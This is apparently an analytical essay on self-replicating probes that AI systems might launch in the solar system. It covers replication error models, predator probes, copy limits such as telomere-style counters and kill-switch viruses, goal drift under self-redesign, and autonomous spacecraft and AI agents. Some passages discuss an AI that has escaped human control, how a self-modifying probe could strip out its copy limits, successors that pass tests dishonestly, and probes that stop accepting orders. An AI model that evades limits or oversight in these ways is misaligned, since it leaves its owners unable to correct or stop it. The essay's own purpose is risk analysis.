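Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983, in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They argued that any civilisation able to build self-replicating probes would see that the probes could endanger their makers and everyone else they met, and would refuse to build them. Centauri Dreams notes that they assumed much faster replication than Tipler did, so their alarm depends partly on that assumption. But fast replication is what makes such probes attractive for use in the solar system, so an AI considering them there would have good reason to share Sagan and Newman's worry.

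Tipler admitted that copies could go wrong but thought engineers could design them so that a seriously altered probe wouldn't work at all. Ellery's *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* proposes a built-in limit on copying, modeled on the limit on how many times human cells divide. If such safeguards work, caution is a reason to launch probes carefully. Sagan and Newman's conclusion requires the stronger claim that no safeguard could make the risk acceptable.

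Wiley sides with Tipler and accuses the critics of "biological bias", the assumption that machines must be less intelligent than people. He says Tipler's supporters imagine a highly advanced civilisation launching brilliant, benevolent probes, while Sagan's supporters imagine one slightly ahead of ours recklessly adding replication to an ordinary spacecraft. The second description fits anything humans are likely to launch soon much better.

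Wiley also argues that if a group of wise and brilliant humans exploring the Galaxy wouldn't turn into a cancer that consumes everything, we shouldn't expect equally intelligent probes to do so. This answers the fear of mindless copying fairly well, but it does less to rule out rivalry, since intelligent human settlers have often fought the countries that sent them, without any mutation or madness.

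The most common reply to Sagan and Newman is the one Ellery gives, that it takes only one exception. Centauri Dreams traces it to the writer and scientist David Brin, who called it the principle of non-exclusiveness. The arithmetic is simple. If n independent parties each have a probability p of launching, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10,000 civilisations each have an independent one in a thousand chance of launching self-replicating probes, at least one launch is almost certain. With five AIs and the same odds, the chance is only 0.5%. But an AI that declines this year can reconsider next year, and if each of the five has the same chance every year for a century, the total rises to about 39%.

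Those figures assume that each decision is independent, which seems doubtful for a handful of AIs. If their developers trained them in similar ways, they might all refuse or all launch for the same reason. One developer could also copy another's decision.

Intelligent builders may not always avoid catastrophic technology. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that governments built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons even though such weapons are suicidal for civilisation. But governments also kept nearly all of them under tight control, which is harder to do with a weapon that copies itself. SpaceDaily's *Are Self Replicating Starships Practical* reports Morris Jones's view that engineering difficulty and fear together make extraterrestrials unlikely to deploy self-replicating machines. The engineering difficulty would have to be very great to deter every civilisation forever, but it could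 easily delay an AI for decades.

### Copies as rivals

Sagan and Newman were thinking of builders who fear their machines, but an AI could have the same fear about copies of itself. In his letter to *Physics Today*, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested that malfunctioning probes could change their motivations and compete with the home world for raw materials. He expected a wise society to keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs, where it had some control over them. The asteroid belt is far closer than that, so his argument is a stronger reason for an AI not to send probes to other stars than for it not to expand near home.

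If an AI's goal is its own survival, a perfect copy will value the copy's survival rather than the original's, and the two could end up fighting over resources such as computer chips. If the goal is about the world, such as proving as many theorems as possible, both want the same outcome and have much less reason to fight. They could still disagree about how to achieve it, because they would have different information. An AI with a selfish goal should therefore be much more reluctant to replicate than one with an impersonal goal, even if neither expects any copying errors.

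Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted in another letter to *Physics Today* that some machines would eventually eat the others, because a finished probe is a richer source of materials than raw rock. This seems especially plausible if chips are scarce. Wiley doubts that predators could stop an interstellar expansion, because they couldn't catch prey that keeps flying outwards at full speed. Escape would be much harder in the solar system, where the probes all circle the same Sun and stay on their asteroids for years.

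An AI could try to prevent trouble by supervising every copy. After 30 doublings, a central inspector that spent one second on each copy would need 34 years to check them all once. The AI would therefore have to make inspectors as fast as it made probes, and the inspectors would be copies too. It might trust them more if they were simple or couldn't build anything, but otherwise it would have the same problem with its inspectors as with its probes.

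An AI that had escaped human control would have particularly good evidence of this danger, because its own makers presumably also expected it to keep the goals they gave it. It might still launch probes if it feared people more than its copies, but a single factory full of unintelligent machines would be safer.

### Prestige and backups

The astronomer Sergey Popov made a different argument for restraint in a Russian newspaper article in May 2026. As Ivliev summarises it, Popov argues that civilisations will hand more and more of their strategic decisions to AI as they become too complex for people to manage, and that a rational AI will reject expanding through the Galaxy if the case for it is mainly prestige or romance. Universe Today adds conquest to the human motives that Popov thinks an AI would drop.

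Popov may be right that some human motives wouldn't hold up under careful examination. The astronomer Greg Matloff's suggested reasons for filling a galaxy with probes, discussed on Centauri Dreams, include a wish to transcend death, which an AI with good backups might not share. But rationality concerns how well someone pursues a goal, and is compatible with wanting to impress people. An AI that faithfully serves a government or billionaire who wants a monument on the Moon might conclude that it should build one. Popov's argument therefore applies best to AIs that can question their owners' aims, or that have none of their owners' vanity.

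Ivliev agrees with Popov about prestige but thinks a rational AI would expand anyway, quietly and on a small scale. He lists six motives: spreading the risk of disaster, preserving knowledge, scientific observation, preserving life, keeping spare computing elsewhere, and keeping future options open. He asks why a rational AI would refuse to make interstellar backups when they take so few resources. His example is a 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light, which needs about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, a tiny amount for a civilisation with large solar collectors in space.

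He expresses the choice as pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster that destroys everything in one place, V is the value of what would be lost, and c is the cost of the backups. But this leaves out the chance that the backup fails, and the chance that the probes cause a disaster of their own. Let r be the share of the risk that the backups remove, d the extra risk they create, and C their cost in the same units as V. The AI should launch only if

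(pr − d) × V > C.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% per century and backups would remove half of it. If the probes add more than half a percentage point of risk, launching them is a mistake even if it is free. A very large V makes the mistake worse, because it multiplies the added risk as well as the benefit. Ivliev's low costs are therefore not enough on their own to rebut Sagan and Newman.

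He does try to keep d small. His probes would copy themselves only within limits, undergo local audits and obey shutdown conditions. He calls a multiplication factor of two or three per probe "well below full von Neumann self-replication". But a population that doubles or triples every generation still grows exponentially, so safety depends on the rule that stops it. The launching civilisation could switch off each probe, but the order would take a century to reach one 100 light-years away, compared with less than an hour for one in the asteroid belt.

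The 10 kg probe also seems too small for the job. Borgue and Hein's design weighs 70 kg and can't make its own computers, even with an asteroid to mine. A 10 kg probe could carry an archive, but turning that archive into a working industry would take much better manufacturing technology than anyone has described. Realistic backup probes would probably be heavier, and there would be fewer of them.

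Ivliev's case for backups is persuasive if the AI cares about survival or knowledge and can keep the copies under control. It is a much better argument for a few well-separated sites than for filling the asteroid belt. To fill the belt, an AI would need a different motive, such as an open-ended desire for energy or computing, and would have to trust a very large number of copies to keep sharing that motive.

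## Models of copying errors, fixed designs and self-modification

A self-replicating probe with a fixed design can't adapt to problems its makers didn't foresee, such as an ore that clogs its refinery. A self-modifying probe could redesign the refinery, but after enough changes it may no longer resemble the probe its makers launched. Nobody has built either kind, so the evidence is limited to arithmetic, simple models and proposed safeguards. It suggests that engineers could keep a stored file intact almost indefinitely. Keeping a factory accurate is harder, and nobody knows how to guarantee that a machine that learns and redesigns itself will keep its original goals.

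### The cost of a fixed design

A design that never changes also goes out of date. If starships keep getting faster, a later crew may overtake one that leaves now, which gives everyone a reason to wait. But waiting too long also delays arrival, and Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, found that there is a best time to leave. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result for a journey of 6 light years, roughly the distance to Barnard's Star. If growth continues at about 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, and the trip would take 145 years.

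In this "wait calculation", if travel time shrinks by a fraction g each year, waiting a year shortens the trip by g times its length. A spacecraft that waits will therefore arrive sooner only while the trip takes longer than 1/g years. Kennedy's 145 years fits travel times that shrink by about 0.7% a year. A trip between asteroids takes about two years, so waiting for a faster spacecraft would lead to an earlier arrival only if travel times shrank by more than half every year.

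Waiting for faster replication makes more sense, because an improvement shortens every doubling. A 100-tonne seed that doubles yearly takes about 54 years to match the mass of the asteroid belt. If engineers on Earth can cut the replication time of their designs by 5% a year, they should wait about 20 years and launch a probe that doubles every four to five months. It would reach that mass about 40 years from now, 14 years sooner than a fixed design launched today. Waiting saves time if replication time falls by more than about 2% a year.

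This assumes, as Kennedy (2013) does for starships, that the travellers' technology stops improving when they leave. Probes in the solar system can receive new plans by radio, so their owners could launch now and send improvements later if the existing factories could make the new parts. Updates from Earth would give much of the benefit of self-modification and leave the decisions with people. But engineers couldn't judge separate changes for a billion probes, so the owners would eventually have to let an AI approve the changes or stop making most of them.

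### Errors in the stored plan

A probe passes on its design by copying a stored description, as in von Neumann's scheme. If the description has L bits and the copier gets each bit wrong with probability R, the chance of a perfect copy is about

e^(−RL).

With 10¹² bits (125 gigabytes) and one error per 10¹² bits copied, a copy contains one error on average (RL = 1), and about 37% of copies are perfect. The chance that a line is still perfect after 50 generations is e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². Even among a million billion such lines, almost certainly none would be perfect.

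The easiest remedy is to copy the file again. The parent can compute a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if any bit in the file changes, and reject a copy whose checksum doesn't match the original's. It would need 2.7 attempts on average to get a perfect copy. Each attempt would take minutes on an ordinary computer, while building the hardware would take months or years.

Radiation can also damage the file in memory, so a probe needs a way to repair it. The probe could store three copies and take a majority vote on each bit. If each copy has a given bit wrong with probability p = 10⁻¹², the vote is wrong only when at least two copies have that bit wrong, which has a probability of about 3p². For the whole file, that gives 3 × 10⁻¹² expected errors per generation and about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 50 generations.

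An error that is very rare in one line can still occur many times in a large population. Fifty doublings produce about 10¹⁵ probes, so about 3,000 errors would appear. With five stored copies, the expected number of errors in the whole population falls to about 10⁻⁸.

Ellery and Eiben propose five copies, like the five computers on the Space Shuttle, together with several layers of error-correcting code. These codes add symbols calculated from the data, which let a decoder find and reverse errors without a complete second copy. One standard spacecraft code adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data, so it takes only 14% more storage, and it can correct up to 16 wrong symbols in each block. Ellery and Eiben say that space systems routinely achieve one error per 10⁹ bits, but that one per 10¹⁵ would be desirable. Copying the NASA lunar factory's 272-billion-bit description would produce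 about 272 errors per copy at the first rate and about one error per 3,700 copies at the second.

All these calculations assume that faults are independent. Suppose that once in a million generations, a fault in the copying equipment damages all the stored copies in the same way. The chance of this over 50 generations is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is over 300,000 times the figure for three independent copies. Keeping the copies on separate hardware would help, and so would comparing files with other probes. But Ellery and Eiben also want to keep their machines from pooling computing power by stopping them from transmitting to one another, which would rule out such comparisons.

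Error correction can only restore a design file to its original state. It can't fix the designers' mistakes or stop a worn cutting tool from making a bad part from a perfect design.

### Errors in the factory

Kowald (2015), in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, argues that inaccurate manufacture would eventually stop any line of probes. His argument starts from living cells. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. If they are too inaccurate, each set of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. If their accuracy is above a critical level, as it normally is in healthy cells, the error rate settles at a stable level.

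A probe's tools make the next probe's tools. If a lathe cuts shafts slightly off-centre, the next lathe will contain those shafts and may cut worse ones. Kowald points out that this can happen "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers, so Ellery and Eiben's codes would not prevent it.

He illustrates the danger with what he calls a toy model. A probe's ability to function, S, falls by a constant factor q in each generation, and the replication time T rises as S approaches a minimum S_d:

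S(n) = qⁿ and T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

He assumes that each generation loses 5% of its function (q = 0.95), that copying stops when 10% remains, and that the first copy takes 500 years. Copying therefore ends after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart and probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. They never get beyond 225 light years, a distance they would have reached in 45,000 years without deterioration.

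The collapse is built into the formula, because any q below 1 eventually leads to it. A slightly different formula allows for both of the outcomes found in cells. Let eₙ be the inaccuracy of the machines in generation n, a the new inaccuracy that each generation adds, and b the share of the parent's inaccuracy that passes to the copy. Then

eₙ₊₁ = a + b × eₙ.

If b is less than 1, the inaccuracy settles at a/(1 − b). For example, if each generation adds 1% and inherits half of its parent's inaccuracy, it settles at 2%. If b is 1 or more, the inaccuracy grows without limit.

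A factory can reduce b by checking parts against something its parent didn't make. It can measure length using the wavelength of light, and it can make flat plates by grinding three of them against one another in turn. Toolmakers on Earth have long used these methods to build machines more accurate than the ones they started with, so a steady loss of 5% per generation isn't inevitable. But a fully closed factory would also have to make the measuring equipment and detect when that equipment was faulty.

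Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe. But he thinks they would have no reason to, because living beings want results within their lifetimes and would accept lower accuracy to replicate faster. He sketches a curve in which replication is fastest at an accuracy too low for indefinite copying, but offers no data to show that the peak lies there. Bad parts cause breakdowns and rework, so a more accurate factory could be faster.

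His argument about motives is also weaker in the asteroid belt. If replication takes a year, 45 generations could pass within the owners' lifetimes, and an AI may have no fixed lifespan at all. The owners could send new measuring equipment from Earth. And because parents keep copying, the average probe after 54 doublings would be only 27 generations from the seed. Under Kowald's assumptions, by generation 27 copying would take five to six times as long as at the start. Expansion would slow greatly, but most lines could still copy themselves.

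*A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) also suggests that hardware is the main obstacle, because materials age and no one has worked out a complete chain of processes from rock to finished parts. It raises the question of whether any material could survive 10,000 years or more of transit. Trips of a few years would avoid most of the aging, but the missing processes matter just as much on an asteroid as at another star.

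### Selection among probes

If probes differ and their descendants inherit the differences, the faster copiers become more common even if nobody wants them to. Suppose a variant copies itself in 10% less time. While the original goes through 100 generations, the variant goes through about 111. If both populations start at the same size and double each generation, the variant ends up outnumbering the original by a factor of 2^11.1, or a little over 2,000.

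The asteroid belt allows only about 54 doublings, so a variant that was there from the start would increase 64-fold relative to other probes. A variant that first appeared in one probe when there were a million would have only 34 doublings left, and would end up as about 14 probes in every million. Selection would have more effect after the belt was full, when probes could multiply only by replacing others that had worn out. If the ratio of variants to other probes rose by 11% in each round of replacement, the variant would go from one in a million to half the population in about 131 rounds.

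Probes that survey asteroids, send reports or inspect their copies have less time to copy themselves. Selection would therefore favour probes that neglected their mission, and even more strongly those that ignored a limit on copying. But a probe that skips too many quality checks produces copies that don't work, so selection would also favour some checking. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves in a simulated world. At high error rates, slow copiers that tolerated errors did better than faster, more fragile ones.

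Selection requires inherited differences, and good error correction removes nearly all the accidental ones. Ellery and Eiben also suggest writing plans so that any error leaves the probe unable to reproduce. Neither precaution helps much with self-modification, because once a probe has deliberately changed its plan, error correction preserves the new version as accurately as the old one.

### Probes that prey on probes

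A variant could also gain by dismantling other probes, as the Nadjs predicted in *Physics Today*. A probe designed to recycle dead neighbours would already have the necessary tools. It would become a predator if it started to mistake working probes for dead ones.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested whether probes that consume other probes could reduce their numbers enough to explain why nobody has seen one. He simulated 500 stars in a ring around the centre of the Galaxy, with probes travelling between neighbouring stars. Prey multiplied by using local material, up to a limit of 20,000 per star in the basic run, while predators multiplied only by consuming prey. One star started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators, and the rest started empty.

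Leaving out travel, the equations for the prey R and predators P at each star are

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = cRP − mP

Here b is the prey's growth rate, K is the limit on prey numbers, d measures how fast predators consume prey, c measures how fast predators multiply as a result, and m is the predators' death rate. Without the limit K, both populations rise and fall in a cycle of 8.6 million years, but the swings die away when the limit is included. When Forgan made travel between stars much rarer, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle. When he let the prey's growth rate vary from star to star, the total number kept oscillating. Large numbers of prey survived in every case, and he concluded that predators don't explain the absence of probes.

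With Forgan's basic values, the equations balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. The predators therefore keep the prey about 95% below the number that the star could support. The number of surviving prey is m/c, which depends only on the predators. If predators were ten times better at turning prey into predators, only about 100 prey would survive at each star. Forgan varied the prey's growth rate, the limit on their numbers and the flow between stars, but kept m and c the same, so his result depends a good deal on the values he chose for the predators.

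Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, changed one important assumption. A mutated probe would probably still be able to mine, so their predators can also multiply without eating prey. With x for prey and y for predators, their equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The new terms are Ay, the predators' growth from mining, and Bx, the rate at which prey mutate into predators. In the main example, predators mine almost as well as prey (A = 0.95, α = 1), 1% of the prey mutate per unit of time, and both populations start at 300. The prey quickly die out. The predators don't starve when the prey are gone, and they continue to grow exponentially at about the rate the original probes would have. The same happens if the mutation occurs only once.

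Both models imply that plenty of probes would remain after predation, but in Chen and colleagues' model, none of the original probes survive. Any useful purpose or safety rule the originals had might disappear with them, and new mutants could later replace the predators in the same way.

Chen and colleagues also warn against a kill code that stops a probe from gathering material once it has changed too much to recognise the original probes as its own kind. Linking recognition to foraging makes a single error more likely to alter both, and could produce predators that eat only the original probes. Chen and colleagues describe exponential growth by the mutants as the desired behaviour, and their advice is for designers who want the expansion to continue. An owner who cared more about control might prefer a predator that couldn't mine, because its numbers would fall when it ran out of prey.

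Neither model includes defences or the possibility that probes run out of raw material. Both also assume that predators appear. With good error correction, a predator would be extremely unlikely to arise by accident, so a deliberate design change seems a more plausible origin.

### Limits on copying and how they could fail

Ellery and Eiben propose freezing their machines' neural networks, which would stop the machines from learning anything new. But another machine would still have to adjust the weights (the strengths of a network's connections) in every new copy, and if that machine were faulty or hostile, it could change the copy's behaviour.

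In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) suggests storing an unchanging program in core rope memory, an old technology that records each bit by threading a wire through or around a magnetic ring, so that changing a bit would require rewiring. At the density he gives, 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, the NASA factory's description would fill a cube 48 metres on each side. Core rope could therefore protect a short program, but a large factory would have to keep its complete plan in denser memory, probably on imported chips.

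Ellery models his generation limit on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as most human cells divide. Each probe would carry a tail of blank memory cells and physically remove one before each round of copying. Its copies would get the shortened tail, and a probe with no cells left couldn't copy itself. With 13 cells and two copies per round, the population would stop at 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. At 100 tonnes per probe, that would be 160 million tonnes of machinery, less than a ten-billionth of the asteroid belt's mass.

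Making two copies per round requires a second counter, and Ellery admits that a fault in it could lead to uncontrolled copying, much like cancer. The risk grows with the population. If each new probe had a one in a million chance of a faulty counter, there would be an 80% chance of at least one faulty counter among 1.6 million probes. The normal probes would stop on schedule, leaving the rest of the belt to the faulty probe and its descendants. Making one copy per round avoids the second counter but takes 20 or 21 rounds to reach a similar population.

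As a backup, Ellery would store a computer virus that activates if a probe starts a third copy in the same round. The virus would rewrite the neural networks so that they could only output their own weights, leaving the probe unable to reproduce. He decided against setting every weight to zero because stray metal whiskers might reconnect the broken circuits. The virus might not activate if the same fault damaged both it and the counter, and it might destroy a healthy probe. A self-modifying probe could remove the virus or build itself a longer tail.

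Another limit is to make every factory depend on materials from one place. Ellery and Eiben's lunar factories would need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central mine near the Moon's south pole, as well as sodium and chlorine from Earth. Whoever ran the mine could stop the copying by withholding its materials. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that supply hubs would become bottlenecks as the factories multiplied, and that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars. Metallic asteroids contain nickel and cobalt, so withholding those metals wouldn't stop probes there.

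A probe with a fixed design can't replace a missing material, but a self-modifying one might find a substitute. Cutting off supplies also leaves existing machines running, at least until they need parts made from the missing material. Other machines might then be their best remaining source of it, so cutting off supplies could encourage the predation described above.

The most restrictive option is to let only a central factory build new machines. Ellery and Eiben consider this impractical because it gives up exponential growth, but they describe a version called EvoSphere that would let designs evolve. Robots' plans can combine freely in software, while a single production centre controls which ones get built. Operators can stop the process by shutting down the centre, but robots already at work keep running.

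Several limits together are safer than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. Three such limits that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in a million cases. That calculation doesn't apply to an AI trying to escape, since it would look for a way around all three. Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone can fully control learning or evolution, and warn that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion of safety. Their warning seems too strong, since a limit that only slows expansion would still give people time to respond.

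### Keeping goals through deliberate change

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) is more optimistic. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could keep institutions faithful to a chosen set of goals for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". The paper covers AI-run institutions in general, but a line of probes could use the same methods.

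Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In*, an edition of the same work, describes how the institution would store whole AI minds that had learned in detail what its founders meant, since written rules are often unclear about new situations. Error correction would protect the stored minds. To protect their thinking as well, several computers would carry out each step and pass on the most common result. The hardware needed to keep errors rare grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Copies in many distant places would guard against local disasters, leaving only global catastrophes and deliberate interference as threats.

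A probe could therefore carry a frozen copy of the original AI and consult it before every change. This would be much better than a paragraph of instructions and would let the rest of the probe learn. But it would only work if the probe kept obeying the frozen AI and the frozen AI had the right goals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that, with enough effort, designers could build an AI that shares an institution's goals. If the designers got those goals wrong, error correction would preserve the mistake. Voting among identical copies wouldn't catch it either, because copies given the same information would tend to make the same misjudgement.

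Today's neural networks store knowledge and behavioral tendencies in the same weights, so training a probe's AI to mine better could also change its goals. The goals would be easier to preserve if they were in a separate file that training didn't change.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied a more basic difficulty in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). An AI can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do, just as a designer can't predict every move of a better chess player, because a designer who could would play just as well. The AI therefore has to base its trust in the successor on more general reasoning. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to foresee what greater intelligences would do.

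The problem is most severe for an AI that acts only on what it can prove. Suppose it uses a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of proof, and wants to build a successor that also relies on T. To approve the successor in advance, it would like to prove that whatever T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, if T is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only for statements X that T can already prove. So the AI can't give general approval even to a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

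The AI could give its successor a weaker system that T can prove sound. But the successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker one, so each generation would lose reasoning power. Researchers have found partial solutions in simplified settings. Some of these solutions use probabilities instead of proofs, but none shows how to check a real neural network that redesigns a mining probe.

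The Gödel machine, which Hein and Baxter suggest as one basis for a self-modifying probe, also has a practical problem, because its proof that a change will earn more reward depends on its description of the world. In Hein and Baxter's example, a probe builds a larger telescope opening, which shifts its centre of mass, makes it use more fuel and shortens its life. A proof that left out the centre of mass would have justified the change. They also cite the mathematician John Myhill's proof that a machine can build a successor with greater theorem-proving ability, which can do the same in turn. Capability can therefore increase from one generation to the next, but the parent can't tell from this what its successor will use the capability for.

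Without a proof, the parent would have to rely on tests, which a successor clever enough to recognise them might pass dishonestly. Even a good test may be inadequate over many generations. If each redesign had a 1% chance of changing the goals unnoticed, about 39% of lines would have changed goals after 50 redesigns. Keeping that share below 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 5,000 per redesign. The risk from redesign is far larger than the 10⁻¹⁰ or so from copying errors, so better error correction would hardly reduce the total.

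Making fewer independent changes would help more. If every probe redesigned itself when it was built, 54 doublings would involve about 18 million billion separate decisions. If probes kept a fixed design except for one update a year, designed and tested by a single centre, there would be 54 decisions. People could examine each update closely and try it on a few probes first. But a single bad or forged update could reach every probe within hours.

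## Evidence on long operation without supervision

Even a probe that got all its design changes from Earth would have to run its own mine and factory between messages, which no machine has done. Spacecraft have kept working for decades, but engineers on Earth step in when something unexpected happens. AI agents, programs in which an AI model takes a series of actions to complete a task, can now handle a much wider range of problems alone than spacecraft can, but mostly in software and over far shorter periods.

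### What signal delays rule out

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so distance sets a minimum delay before anyone on Earth can respond to a problem.

| Place | One-way delay | Round trip | What remote control can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | Catch a slipping tool |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | Steer a vehicle, or stop a jammed drill before it burns out |
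| Neptune | about 4 hours | about 8 hours | Save a furnace that is losing heat |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | Direct repairs, or approve each new generation |

A radio signal takes about half an hour to an hour to travel to the asteroid belt and back. Live control has worked on the Moon, where Soviet operators drove two Lunokhod rovers using television images in the early 1970s.

Many important decisions can wait a few hours, including which asteroid to visit next and whether to build another factory. If probes double in number every year, their population grows by less than 0.1% in the time a signal takes to travel from Earth to Neptune and back. A population at the nearest other star would grow more than 300-fold while waiting for a reply from Earth.

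Voyager 1 shows that people can correct a machine even beyond Neptune. In November 2023 the spacecraft, launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data because a memory chip had failed. Engineers moved the affected software to other parts of the memory and received readable data again about five months later, although each signal took 22.5 hours to arrive.

If probes in the solar system drifted from their purpose, distance alone wouldn't stop their owners from correcting them, but the owners would have to notice the problem first. After the number of probes had doubled 20 times, checking each one for five minutes a day would take about 11,000 people working eight-hour days.

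The owners would also need authority over the probes, meaning that someone has the right to send the order and the probes obey it. A company, its government and the AI running the expansion might disagree about who has that right. If a probe has stopped accepting orders, it matters little whether they take 20 minutes or four years to arrive.

### What spacecraft have done alone

When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it usually enters safe mode, in which it stops most activities and waits for instructions. Hein and Baxter note that Mars rovers similarly stop or back away from unexpected obstacles, and that today's probes generally wait for orders when they meet something new. They point out that waiting for orders wouldn't work at Alpha Centauri.

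Stopping to wait for help would also work for a factory in the asteroid belt, but it would slow replication. If the factory stopped once a week and waited a day each time, a replication time of 12 months would become 14. Stopping can also damage equipment, since metal may solidify inside an idle furnace. A rover can usually stand still safely, but a factory would need a safe way to shut down each process.

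In May 1999 NASA tested a program called Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, an experimental spacecraft. Engineers gave the program a list of goals instead of step-by-step commands, and it made its own plan, carried it out and diagnosed faults. The engineers simulated several failures, including a thruster that wouldn't fire, and Remote Agent found ways around them.

During the first run, however, a timing error left part of Remote Agent waiting indefinitely, so it didn't switch off the engine as planned. Engineers took back control, found the cause and completed the experiment with a shorter second run. Remote Agent could handle spacecraft faults its designers had anticipated, but it needed people to deal with a fault in its own software. A probe far from help would need a second system that could restart or replace its main control software.

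Mars rovers have used self-driving for much longer. Perseverance's system, AutoNav, maps the ground ahead and steers around rocks while the rover is moving. It handled nearly 90% of the roughly 18 km the rover drove in its first Martian year, and the longest stretch without human review was about 700 metres. Rovers can also choose interesting rocks to analyse, but people still decide where the rovers go and what they study.

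In December 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates Perseverance, also handed part of the route planning to Claude, a language model that can interpret images. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and chose the waypoints, the fixed points where the rover starts following new instructions. Human planners normally place these no more than 100 metres apart.

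According to *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, an account by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, although JPL describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners". According to Anthropic, they also made minor changes to the route. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided the route there more finely. ScienceAlert's headline, *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control for Two Days*,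 is therefore an overstatement.

Claude planned the route on Earth, and AutoNav steered the rover on Mars. The experiment is mainly evidence that AI can reduce the human attention each machine needs. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time spent planning routes, so the same staff could plan for twice as many rovers, all else being equal. For a population of probes that doubles every year, that would delay the shortage of supervisors by a year. Supervisors could keep up for longer only if AI also took over the checking, which people did in this experiment.

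Checking matters because mistakes on another planet can be permanent. In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit got stuck in sand and never got out. A population of self-replicating probes could tolerate more such losses than NASA can, provided the copies didn't all repeat the same mistake.

### How long a task AI agents can complete

The most widely used measure of how much AI agents can do alone is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, estimates this horizon for leading models using more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals to time most of the tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the success rates.

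In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long it can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

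Between 2019 and early 2025, METR's 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon. If either trend continued, the 50% horizon would grow from 16 hours to a full-time working year of about 2,000 hours, or about seven doublings, in roughly two and a half to four years.

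But that wouldn't show that an agent could supervise a year-long replication cycle. A 50% success rate is far too low for a long series of steps that all have to work, unless the agent can detect its failures and retry. Suppose the cycle has 125 tasks, each with an independent 50% chance of success. If the probe never notices its failures, the chance that the copy works is about 2 × 10⁻³⁸. If it notices every failure and can try again, it needs about 250 attempts on average to finish all 125 tasks.

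Retrying doesn't always help, though. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third. If a replication cycle contained one essential task that the agent always failed, no number of retries would produce a copy.

Extrapolating from software to mining and manufacturing is also hard. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can check the results. An agent can usually delete bad code and start again, but if it cracks its only furnace, it may have no way to make another. A bad printed bearing may also look perfect at first and fail months later. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Nobody has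 a comparable set of mining and manufacturing tasks on which to measure a trend.

A probe might not need a time horizon anywhere near a year, because much of a factory's work is repetitive and METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. The probe would need a horizon long enough for its hardest single problem, such as finding out why a refinery's output has slowly become less pure. No such refinery exists, so nobody knows how long that would take a person.

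### Running a business for a simulated year

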